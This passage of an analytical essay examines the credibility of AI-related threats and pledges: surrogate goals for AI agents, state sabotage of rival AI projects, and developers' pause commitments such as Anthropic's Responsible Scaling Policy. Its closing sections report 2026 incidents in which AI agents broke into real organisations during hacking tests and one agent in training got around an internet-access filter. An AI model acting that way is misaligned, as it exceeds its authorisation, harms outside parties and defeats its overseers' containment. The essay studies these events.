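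Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300, the advertising would cost him $1,000, and his agent gives in 60% of the time. Alice gains $100 if Bob leaves.

| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's expected loss | 0.6 × $300 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $580 | 0.6 × $300 = $180 |
| Alice's expected gain | 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20 | 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20 |

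Bob saves $400 on average and Alice is no worse off. If Bob's agent instead refused all threats, Alice would lose any chance to gain, so she would have a reason to resist that policy.

This works only if the substitute threat is harmless to Bob and costs Alice as much as the original, and if Alice believes that the agent cares equally about both. But once Alice threatens to burn money, Bob would do better if his agent refused, because giving in costs him $300 and refusing costs him nothing. If Alice expects the agent to refuse, she will threaten to advertise instead. Surrogate goals therefore depend on an agent following a policy, or acting on a goal it has acquired, even when a different act would be better for the person it represents.

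Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether models gave in to both equally often. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on examples worked best, closely followed by a method with three steps:

1. One prompt asks the model whether the threat is a surrogate threat.
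2. If it is, a second prompt asks the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat.
3. A third prompt asks the model to respond to the rewritten threat, without mentioning surrogate goals.

A fourth method added training to improve the rewriting step. In the three-step methods, the model that decides whether to give in isn't told that the threat is harmless, so it has no basis for treating it differently from a harmful one.

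The training had more side effects than the three-step method. In tests where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the training changed the model's behavior by about 9% on average, compared with 1% to 5% for the three-step method.

The experiments used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers had to adjust the instructions to get useful default behavior. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless ones. The experiments tested only how the target responds, not whether a threatener would believe that the agent had the new goal, or choose to threaten it.

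### Private information and other difficulties

If the two threats are equally attractive, Alice may still threaten to advertise. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But if Alice didn't know about the surrogate goal, she would threaten to advertise anyway, and Bob would be more likely to lose the $1,000.

Bob also may not know what each threat would cost the person making it, including damage to their reputation. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers cases where threateners know more about these costs than their targets do. Suppose another rival, Carol, would also gain $100 if Bob left, but advertising against him would cost her $180 once she counts the damage to her reputation. Threatening to advertise is worth 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $180 = −$12 to her, so she doesn't do it. If she can threaten to burn $100 instead, the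 threat is worth $20, so the surrogate goal exposes Bob to a threat he wouldn't otherwise have faced.

Bob could require anyone who threatens the surrogate goal to burn $180. Carol would then make no threat, but Alice would go back to threatening to advertise. If Bob can't tell the two apart, no single amount works for both.

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* also describes a tension between making the new goal credible and keeping it from interfering with the agent's other aims. Alice might be easier to convince if the agent protected money from burning in every situation, but that would waste Bob's resources.

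### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. The players agree to replace their game with one that has the same strategic structure but in which every outcome is at least as good for each player, and at least one is better. They don't have to agree on what would have happened in the original game.

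Two players in a game of Chicken may both expect to win, so an agreement to toss a coin for the win would seem like a loss to each. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead let the players choose symbolic moves and commit in advance to what they will really do for each combination. In their example, a crash is worth −9 to each player, and the outcome that replaces it is worth −2 on average. The winner still gets 5, but the loser gets 3 instead of 1. If both swerve, each gets 4 instead of 3. The new payoffs are all half the old ones plus 2.5, so each player has the same incentives as before. The agreement can't remove the crash entirely, because the outcome has to stay bad enough to keep those incentives the same. If both players choose the symbolic version of driving straight, they really do so with a probability of 5/12.

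The running example also has a safe Pareto improvement if the defender and the opportunist can make payments and destroy some of their own wealth. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | What happens under the agreement | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10, 0 | Nothing changes | 10, 0 |
| Unanswered attack | 2, 4 | No attack; the defender pays the opportunist 4 | 6, 4 |
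| Answered attack | 0, −6 | Nobody fights; the defender destroys 5 and the opportunist destroys 6 | 5, −6 |

The opportunist's payoffs stay the same, and each of the defender's payoffs becomes half its original value plus 5. The defender would still rather not retaliate, and the opportunist still attacks only if it expects no retaliation. Whatever they would have done in the original game, neither is worse off, and the defender is better off if the opportunist would have attacked.

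Without payments, this wouldn't be possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in a two-player game, destroying wealth isn't enough if at least two outcomes are already efficient, meaning that neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the running example, no attack and an unanswered attack are both efficient. They also show that improvements are nearly always possible if the players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result, unless the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

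AI agents might be able to build such an agreement into their programs. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that first work out what they would do by default. If that would lead to wasteful conflict, they switch to an outcome at least as good for both sides.

All of these proposals assume that players would treat the new game like the old one. Someone who would back down from a real war might not back down when the worst outcome is a financial loss. In the running example, the peaceful attacker, which would never really attack, might make a symbolic attack to collect a payment of 4. The opportunist also gains nothing from the agreement, so it has no reason to sign and might demand a share of the defender's gain.

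The agreement must also be binding. If the opportunist attacks symbolically and the defender retaliates symbolically, both must destroy their own wealth even though doing so no longer gains them anything. If either could refuse, the other would have no more reason to believe in the symbolic retaliation than in a real one.

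## Are states' threats to sabotage rival AI projects credible?

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that any great power that feared domination by a rival would sabotage the rival's effort to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, before it succeeded. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with Mutual Assured Destruction.

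Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM relies on preemption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. This difference matters because a state that sabotages a rival's project in time may be better off for it, while the defender in the running example is never better off for having retaliated.

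### Triggers, methods and safeguards

Hendrycks and his coauthors wanted to deter "destabilizing" AI projects, which could upset the balance of power. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

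MIRI's critique *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes the threatened actions as an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that physical strikes might hit the computing and energy infrastructure that AI training needs. Starting with smaller attacks gives the rival a chance to back down.

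Under the proposal, states would try to make the standoff more stable by discussing their red lines, telling each other how they would escalate, and accepting inspections of their data centers. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible, since a state that did so might appear to be preparing to seek dominance.

### When sabotage is worth carrying out

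Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 10 and domination by a rival at 0. Sabotaging the rival's AI project has a 60% chance of stopping it and lowers the value of either outcome by 2. If the project would otherwise certainly lead to domination, leaving it alone is worth 0 and sabotaging it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. The state should therefore sabotage the project even if the act is judged apart from the policy. Lewis made a similar point about nuclear counterattacks that would destroy weapons the enemy hadn't yet fired.

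The state would sabotage the rival's project whether or not it had threatened to. Its announcement is therefore more like a warning than a threat, and even a rival that ignores all threats on principle has reason to take it seriously.

But the state can't be sure that the project would lead to domination, and sabotage might start a war. Let d be the chance of domination if the state leaves the project alone. Leaving it alone is then worth 10(1 − d). Sabotage reduces the chance of domination to 0.4d, so sabotage is worth 10(1 − 0.4d) − 2 if there is no war. Suppose a war would be worth −30.

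| Chance of domination if left alone | Value of leaving it alone | Value of sabotage without a war | Highest chance of war at which sabotage is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 75% | 2.5 | 5 | 7.1% |
| 50% | 5 | 6 | 2.8% |
| 25% | 7.5 | 7 | none |

With these invented numbers, sabotage is never worthwhile if the chance of domination is below one in three. The threat's credibility therefore depends on how dangerous the saboteur thinks the project is.

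In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. Progress might be gradual enough that no country gets far ahead, a country that fell behind might steal the leader's model, and nuclear forces might survive an AI-assisted attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could make a small lead decisive, and that states can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this.

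A threat's credibility also depends on timing. If the rival already has an advantage that nobody can reverse, attacking leaves the state with a payoff of −2 instead of 0. The state is then in the same position as the defender in the running example after an attack. The threats connected with MAIM should therefore be assessed separately.

| Threat | What carrying it out could achieve | Is it worth carrying out at the time? |
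|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a project before it succeeds | Stop or delay it | Yes, if the danger is great enough and the risk of war small enough |
| Carry out minor sabotage as a warning | Persuade the rival to change course | Yes, if the rival is likely enough to respond |
| Attack other targets until the rival allows inspections | Obtain the inspections | Only if the rival is likely enough to give in |
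| Attack other targets to punish a project that has already ended | Nothing further in this dispute | No |
| Strike after the rival has an irreversible advantage | Nothing | No |
| Retaliate for sabotage already suffered | Perhaps prevent more sabotage | Only if more is likely and retaliation would prevent it |

### Why a credible threat might not deter

A state may be willing to sabotage its rival's AI project but still be unable to deter the rival from starting it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection from "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage", an essay by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. If the rival stops its AI program, it loses the program, which is essentially all it would lose to sabotage, so it may decide to carry on and see what happens. In Zagare's terms, the threat is credible but not capable.

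Suppose an attempt to sabotage a rival's project has a 60% chance of success. By continuing, the rival would gain 10 from a decisive advantage if sabotage failed and lose 4 if it succeeded. By stopping, it would get 0. The expected value of continuing is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6, so the rival continues. The loss from successful sabotage would have to exceed about 6.7 to deter it.

The saboteur could make up the difference by also threatening to attack other things the rival values. MIRI describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an act less likely to succeed, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the act succeeds. Denial is usually more stable. Punishment also brings back the original puzzle of why a state would carry out its threat, because once sabotage has stopped the project, the saboteur gains nothing more in this dispute by attacking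 a port or a power station.

MIRI adds that a cautious government might stop even when the expected value favors going ahead. But fear of what a rival might do could make governments accept risks they would normally avoid.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected a strong response. They also think a threat of sabotage would be useful even if it failed to stop the rival's project. The rival might switch to less dangerous methods, or spend money on protection that would otherwise have gone to research. If the rival rejected inspections and negotiations, others would have better evidence of its intentions.

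Stopping may also be worth more than 0 if the other side stops too. In the example, the rival would stop if it valued a joint halt at more than 1.6. This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's view that sabotage is a way to enforce agreements that neither side would trust the other to keep voluntarily. It also means the saboteur has to offer restraint too.

### Can anyone see the red line?

MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing it, the deterring state must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. The deterring state must also have the capability and the will to respond, the response must harm the rival more than crossing the line would benefit it, and the rival must take both the harm and the benefit into account.

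MIRI thinks MAIM fails mainly because states would struggle to tell when a rival had crossed a red line. A rival could approach a recursion by giving AI systems a little more of the research each month, so there might never be an obvious moment to act. Developers can't reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. Wildeford and Delaney add that future projects might use hidden or widely scattered data centers.

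Inspections would help, but the proposal relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain them. MIRI calls this circular, because without inspections a state can't detect what it is threatening to respond to, so its threat isn't credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state could begin with espionage and work toward inspections. They also dispute that a recursion would be too fast to stop. Another critic, David Abecassis, suggested it might take days or weeks, but they say most projections are for months or years. If a recursion did prove too fast, inspections would let states enforce an earlier red line.

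They also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a government would know if its power grid had gone down, whereas it might not know that anything had happened in a rival's AI project. Vague red lines can make a rival more cautious, but they don't help the saboteur tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

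MIRI would move the red line back to things that are easier to see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. This would mean giving up or delaying some of the benefits of AI. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* had proposed something similar, an international moratorium whose members would be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

An earlier red line is easier to monitor but may be harder to enforce credibly. A new chip factory is much less likely to lead to domination than a recursion already under way. If the chance of domination is only 25%, the saboteur in the example would rather leave the factory alone, so the threat again depends on the saboteur's willingness to follow a policy when the act isn't worthwhile. A treaty could help, because a state that secretly broke one would look more dangerous than a state that had never signed.

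The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo helped write, describes a scenario in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and deliberately make their computing power vulnerable to each other, entering "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". But each country would be safer if only its rivals' computers were vulnerable, so each has a reason to hide or protect some of its own.

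### Is a delay enough?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers who discovered tampering could go back to an earlier copy of the model. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Air strikes might also miss much of the hardware. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's critique draws on, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides kept making progress. MIRI acknowledges that the sample of exercises is small.

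Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are more exposed than this. The data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. Most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would take time and make it less competitive.

They also hope only to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify, rather than halt them permanently. Suppose a state loses 2 by sabotaging a rival and postpones domination by only a year. Sabotage is still worthwhile if there is more than a 20% chance that something will remove the danger during that year, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. An agreement might do this, or the saboteur might catch up. If neither happens, the saboteur faces the same choice the following year,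 and each new attack brings another risk of war.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader defending the proposal argued that stealing a rival's model could also count as sabotage, because what matters is the gap between the two sides. Theft can close that gap without destroying anything. But it also leaves more parties with a dangerous system, which doesn't help if the main fear is that nobody will be able to control it.

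### Retaliation for sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection to the threat's credibility is that the target could deter sabotage with a threat of its own. In 2018, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than a nuclear war.

The American threat has the weakness that MAIM avoids. Retaliating wouldn't restore a ruined data center, and a nuclear strike could provoke one in return. But the threat doesn't have to be very believable, because a small chance of a terrible outcome can deter, as with Schelling's shared risks. In the example, a 12% chance of war is enough to prevent sabotage even when domination is otherwise certain, and 3% when the chance of domination is 50%.

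Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could go further by committing itself in advance to massive retaliation, protecting its AI projects and concealing how advanced they are. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. However, concealment could lead a rival to assume the worst and attack early.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that without agreed limits states would still attack each other's projects, with less warning and less idea of how the other side would respond. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defense against it, and they expect international norms to change as governments understand the stakes. Wildeford and Delaney point out that training an AI system is currently a normal activity, unlike firing missiles at a data center.

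This reply gives a reason to prefer organized sabotage to disorganized sabotage. It doesn't make a counterattack less likely, since the target may sincerely believe that it was building something harmless and that the saboteur struck first.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing a project is itself a deterrent. Secrecy would make retaliation less likely. But under the proposal, states also use small attacks to show that a particular state objects and is willing to go further. The target can't learn that if it thinks the failure was an accident or blames the wrong country.

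### Pledging not to use an advantage

A leading state might avoid sabotage by promising not to exploit its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it had AI systems that made doing so easy.

Such a promise is structured like one of Gauthier's assurances. By the time the leading state has to keep it, the state has already benefited from not being attacked along the way. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the state should keep the promise if restraint leaves it better off than if it had never promised. Patell and Guest start from Selten's stricter test, under which others believe a commitment because keeping it would be rational when the time came, but they note that people may in practice believe commitments that fail this test.

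They describe two difficulties in predicting whether the leading state would keep its word. An advantage of this kind would change what it could gain by breaking its word, so its present behavior may be a poor guide. Its intentions might also change, either because new leaders took office or power changed the existing ones.

A leading state can't prove its restraint by spending money as a sign of goodwill. Suppose it gets 0 if others attack it and 60 if it coexists with them. A restrained government values domination at less than 60, while an aggressive one values it at 100. The restrained government would pay up to 60 to avoid an attack, but the aggressive one would pay up to 100 for the chance to dominate later. The aggressive government will therefore match any amount the restrained one is willing to pay, whether at once or in installments.

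The cost has to depend on whether the state keeps its promise. A public pledge might create such a cost by putting the state's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer have the power to punish the state. Patell and Guest find escrow more promising. The state would set aside assets that it would lose if it broke the promise. In the example, the assets would have to be worth more than 40. If domination were worth 10,000, they would have to be worth more than 9,940, and it is hard to imagine a government agreeing to that.

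The state could also try to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that couldn't design decisive weapons or would refuse to. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their systems should behave. But they can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Other countries would need proof that the systems they knew about were safe and that there were no secret ones. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same limits, which could make later mistakes harder to correct.

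A weaker promise may still be useful if the other side is already unsure. Suppose a rival sees an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would get one, and a 75% chance that it would then use it to dominate others. The overall chance of domination is 48%, which is high enough to make sabotage worthwhile in the earlier example if there is no risk of war. If modest measures lower the last figure to 50%, the overall chance falls to 32%, just below the one-in-three limit, and the rival would do better to wait. The promise might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

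Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of deliberately building trust. Pledges and sabotage could also work together, since a rival only partly reassured by pledges may still want to be able to stop the project.

### Positions in 2026

American researchers have continued to discuss sabotage as an option for governments. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which the former White House official Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers how the United States and China might compete over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide range of tasks. It recommends that American policymakers use a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might prevent China from building AGI, and that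 they prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

The press coverage was more dramatic. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* takes its headline from one of the options Stokes discusses. In the passages it quotes, Stokes says cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and calls physical attacks the final and most dangerous option.

The options TechRadar describes include sabotage after China already has AGI, which may not be too late. CNAS doesn't assume that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate the other, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. If CNAS is right, sabotage could be useful for longer than MAIM assumes, but waiting would also be less dangerous.

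*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an opinion article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, described talk of attacking civilian infrastructure as indistinguishable from terrorism and pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons. The article isn't a statement of government policy, but it gives little sign that such attacks are becoming more acceptable in China. The two countries' leaders did at least discuss AI in Beijing in May 2026, according to CNAS, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

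Other proposals depend less on threats. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a strategy from the research organization RAND that would keep America's options open and invest in ways to track foreign AI systems and verify agreements. Tracking and verification would both help with the problem of red lines. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever weapons a rival's AI produces. Mueller was one of the writers who doubted that sabotage would deter. Resilience protects a country whether or not anyone believes its threats, but it also makes sabotage less effective, and MAIM depends on both sides remaining vulnerable to sabotage.

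## Are AI developers' pledges to pause or shut down credible?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to stop in certain circumstances, and others have to take their restraint on trust, as they do with governments. A developer might pledge to stop its own work if its models become too dangerous or if its rivals also stop, or to shut down a system that misbehaves.

| Pledge | Who should respond | When the developer benefits | When it pays |
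|---|---|---|---|
| Stop its own work at a danger threshold | The public, employees, governments and rivals | At once, through trust | When it reaches the threshold |
| Stop if rivals stop | Rivals | When they stop | As soon as it stops too |
| Shut down a system that misbehaves | Users, governments and perhaps the system itself | At once, through trust, and later by ending the harm | When it withdraws a valuable product |

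Developers' pledges to stop work are assurances, like a promise to help with a neighbor's harvest, except that developers can stop at the same moment and watch each other. A pledge to shut down a system is also an assurance to the public, but it may be a threat to the system if the system understands it and has something to lose.

Suppose a developer pledges to pause if one of its models reaches a danger threshold. The pledge earns it trust worth 3, because recruitment becomes easier and regulators apply less pressure. If a model later reaches the threshold, the developer loses 5 by pausing if its rivals carry on and 1 if they pause too, even after counting the value it places on avoiding the danger. By then it has already benefited from the trust, so a developer that judges each act on its own will carry on unless it would lose more by breaking the pledge than by pausing.

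Under Gauthier's test for assurances, the developer should keep its word if its rivals pause, because it ends up with 3 − 1 = 2, which is better than never having pledged. If they carry on, keeping the pledge would leave it with 3 − 5 = −2, so the developer should break it. Making the pledge may still have been a good gamble. If there was a 30% chance of having to pause alone, and no loss otherwise, making the pledge and always keeping it was worth 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average.

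### Anthropic's pause commitment

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it lacked the safeguards that its models' abilities required. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run it.

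To get early warning, Anthropic would test models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, and at least every three months. If a model set off a warning before the next safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the danger was real, it wouldn't resume until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

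Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. It would loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe, and after consulting governments. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, describes the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

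Anthropic later widened the exception for rivals. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic kept this exception in a footnote to version 2.2, in May 2025. It reasoned that its own models would add little to the danger in that case, and it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

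Anthropic did follow some burdensome parts of the policy. It put the third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025. It also published a list of lapses from the policy's first year, including tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. But none of this required a long pause while rivals moved ahead.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that reaching the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced that threshold and dropped the general commitment to pause.

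| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | Its models outrun the required safeguards | It has a clear lead and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards and its own fall short |
| If rivals carry on without safeguards | Version 1.0 made an exception only for an extreme emergency; version 2.0 onward allowed weaker safeguards | No commitment to delay |
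| Stronger safeguards for future models | Anthropic's own commitments | Partly recommendations to the whole industry |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body | The same |

The commitments to delay in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) apply only to "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Even if Anthropic has a lead, it has to delay only until it no longer believes the lead is significant. The new version does add public safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models, including unreleased models that pose significant extra risk.

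### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics made of that

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

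In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and by the time a longer laboratory study finished, more powerful models were available. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged. RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

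Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though people could easily have thought the company was "binding [itself] to the mast". A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

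In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger TheZvi reported that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and some now considered all such pledges worthless. Yudkowsky said he had never had any confidence in the policy and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a reader asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

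Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, were at first mostly critical of the change but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the exception when needed, or drop the pledge openly. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred that it drop the pledge openly, partly because they had already doubted that it would pause.

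But they also noted that the change gave up a credible signal. A pause would have shown that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have led others to act. A report in which Anthropic admits the risk is too high but defends a release wouldn't have the same effect. They suggested that Anthropic could have promised things within its own power, such as a minimum budget for safety work or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

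The change fits the example closely. Anthropic retained a commitment to delay when it has a lead or its rivals are also careful, since delay sets it back less then, but dropped the commitment for cases in which delay could set it back most. By then it had received some of what it hoped to gain, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. MacIntosh calls this pattern the reversion problem, in which an intention stops being useful to an agent once others have responded to it.

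Anthropic could reply that circumstances had changed. Gauthier allowed agents to drop intentions when they met circumstances they hadn't foreseen. But Anthropic says it recognized from the start that one company alone might be unable to provide the later safeguards, and hoped governments would have joined in by then, so the outcome looks more like a failed gamble than an unforeseen change. Anthropic also says it revised the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, so nobody can tell whether it would have paused. The episode does show that Anthropic could cancel the commitment by following its own procedures.

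The remaining commitments may rarely apply. One applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every relevant rival can make a strong case for safety. With five rivals and an independent 90% chance of obtaining such evidence about each, Anthropic would have a 59% chance of obtaining it about all five.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is an assurance to the rival, which could then take more care because it wouldn't have to worry about OpenAI overtaking it.

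A rival would have trouble relying on OpenAI's promise to assist it, because OpenAI would decide whether the rival shared its values, how close the rival was to AGI and what assistance meant. The promise had already helped OpenAI's reputation before any rival came close. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cites the promise as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

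OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, don't mention stepping aside for a rival, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also describes a change of emphasis since 2018, toward the economic benefits of AI. Leaving out the promise gives rivals less reason to count on it, though that isn't the same as formally withdrawing it.

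In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. This clause is easy to believe because relaxing safeguards saves the company money. But it is a poor deterrent, since a developer careless enough to release such a system may not mind if others become careless too. If several companies have clauses like this, one careless release can weaken all their pledges.

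Whether companies could instead stop together depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (2026), Kluth compares the present race to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side must assume the other could cheat. He would prefer a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

Suppose two developers each get 5 if both pause and 2 if neither does, and a developer that pauses alone gets 0. If carrying on alone is worth 6, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and both carry on. If both are worried enough about the danger to value carrying on alone at only 4, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, and each should pause if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to pause. Inspections that raise each developer's confidence above that level would be enough to get both to pause in the Stag Hunt, but the Prisoner's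 Dilemma would also require a penalty greater than 1 for carrying on.

### The stoppages of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking abilities. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused internal work on its model Astra that didn't meet new controls. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

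Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into real organizations because the company had set up the tests wrongly. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

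OpenAI paused work again in September 2026. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in training got around a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

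OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), reported that the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Rivals continued to introduce new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, though with restricted access at first.

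| What stopped | Did a published policy require it? | How stopping served the company |
|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's work on Astra, August | Possibly | It could strengthen its controls before release |
| Other OpenAI training, August | Unclear | It reduced the risk of another break-in |
| Anthropic's outside hacking tests and riskier training | Not under its commitments to delay | It reduced the risk of another break-in |
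| OpenAI's training, testing and tool use, September | Unclear | It could repair its containment |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | It avoided selling a product that might exceed its instructions |

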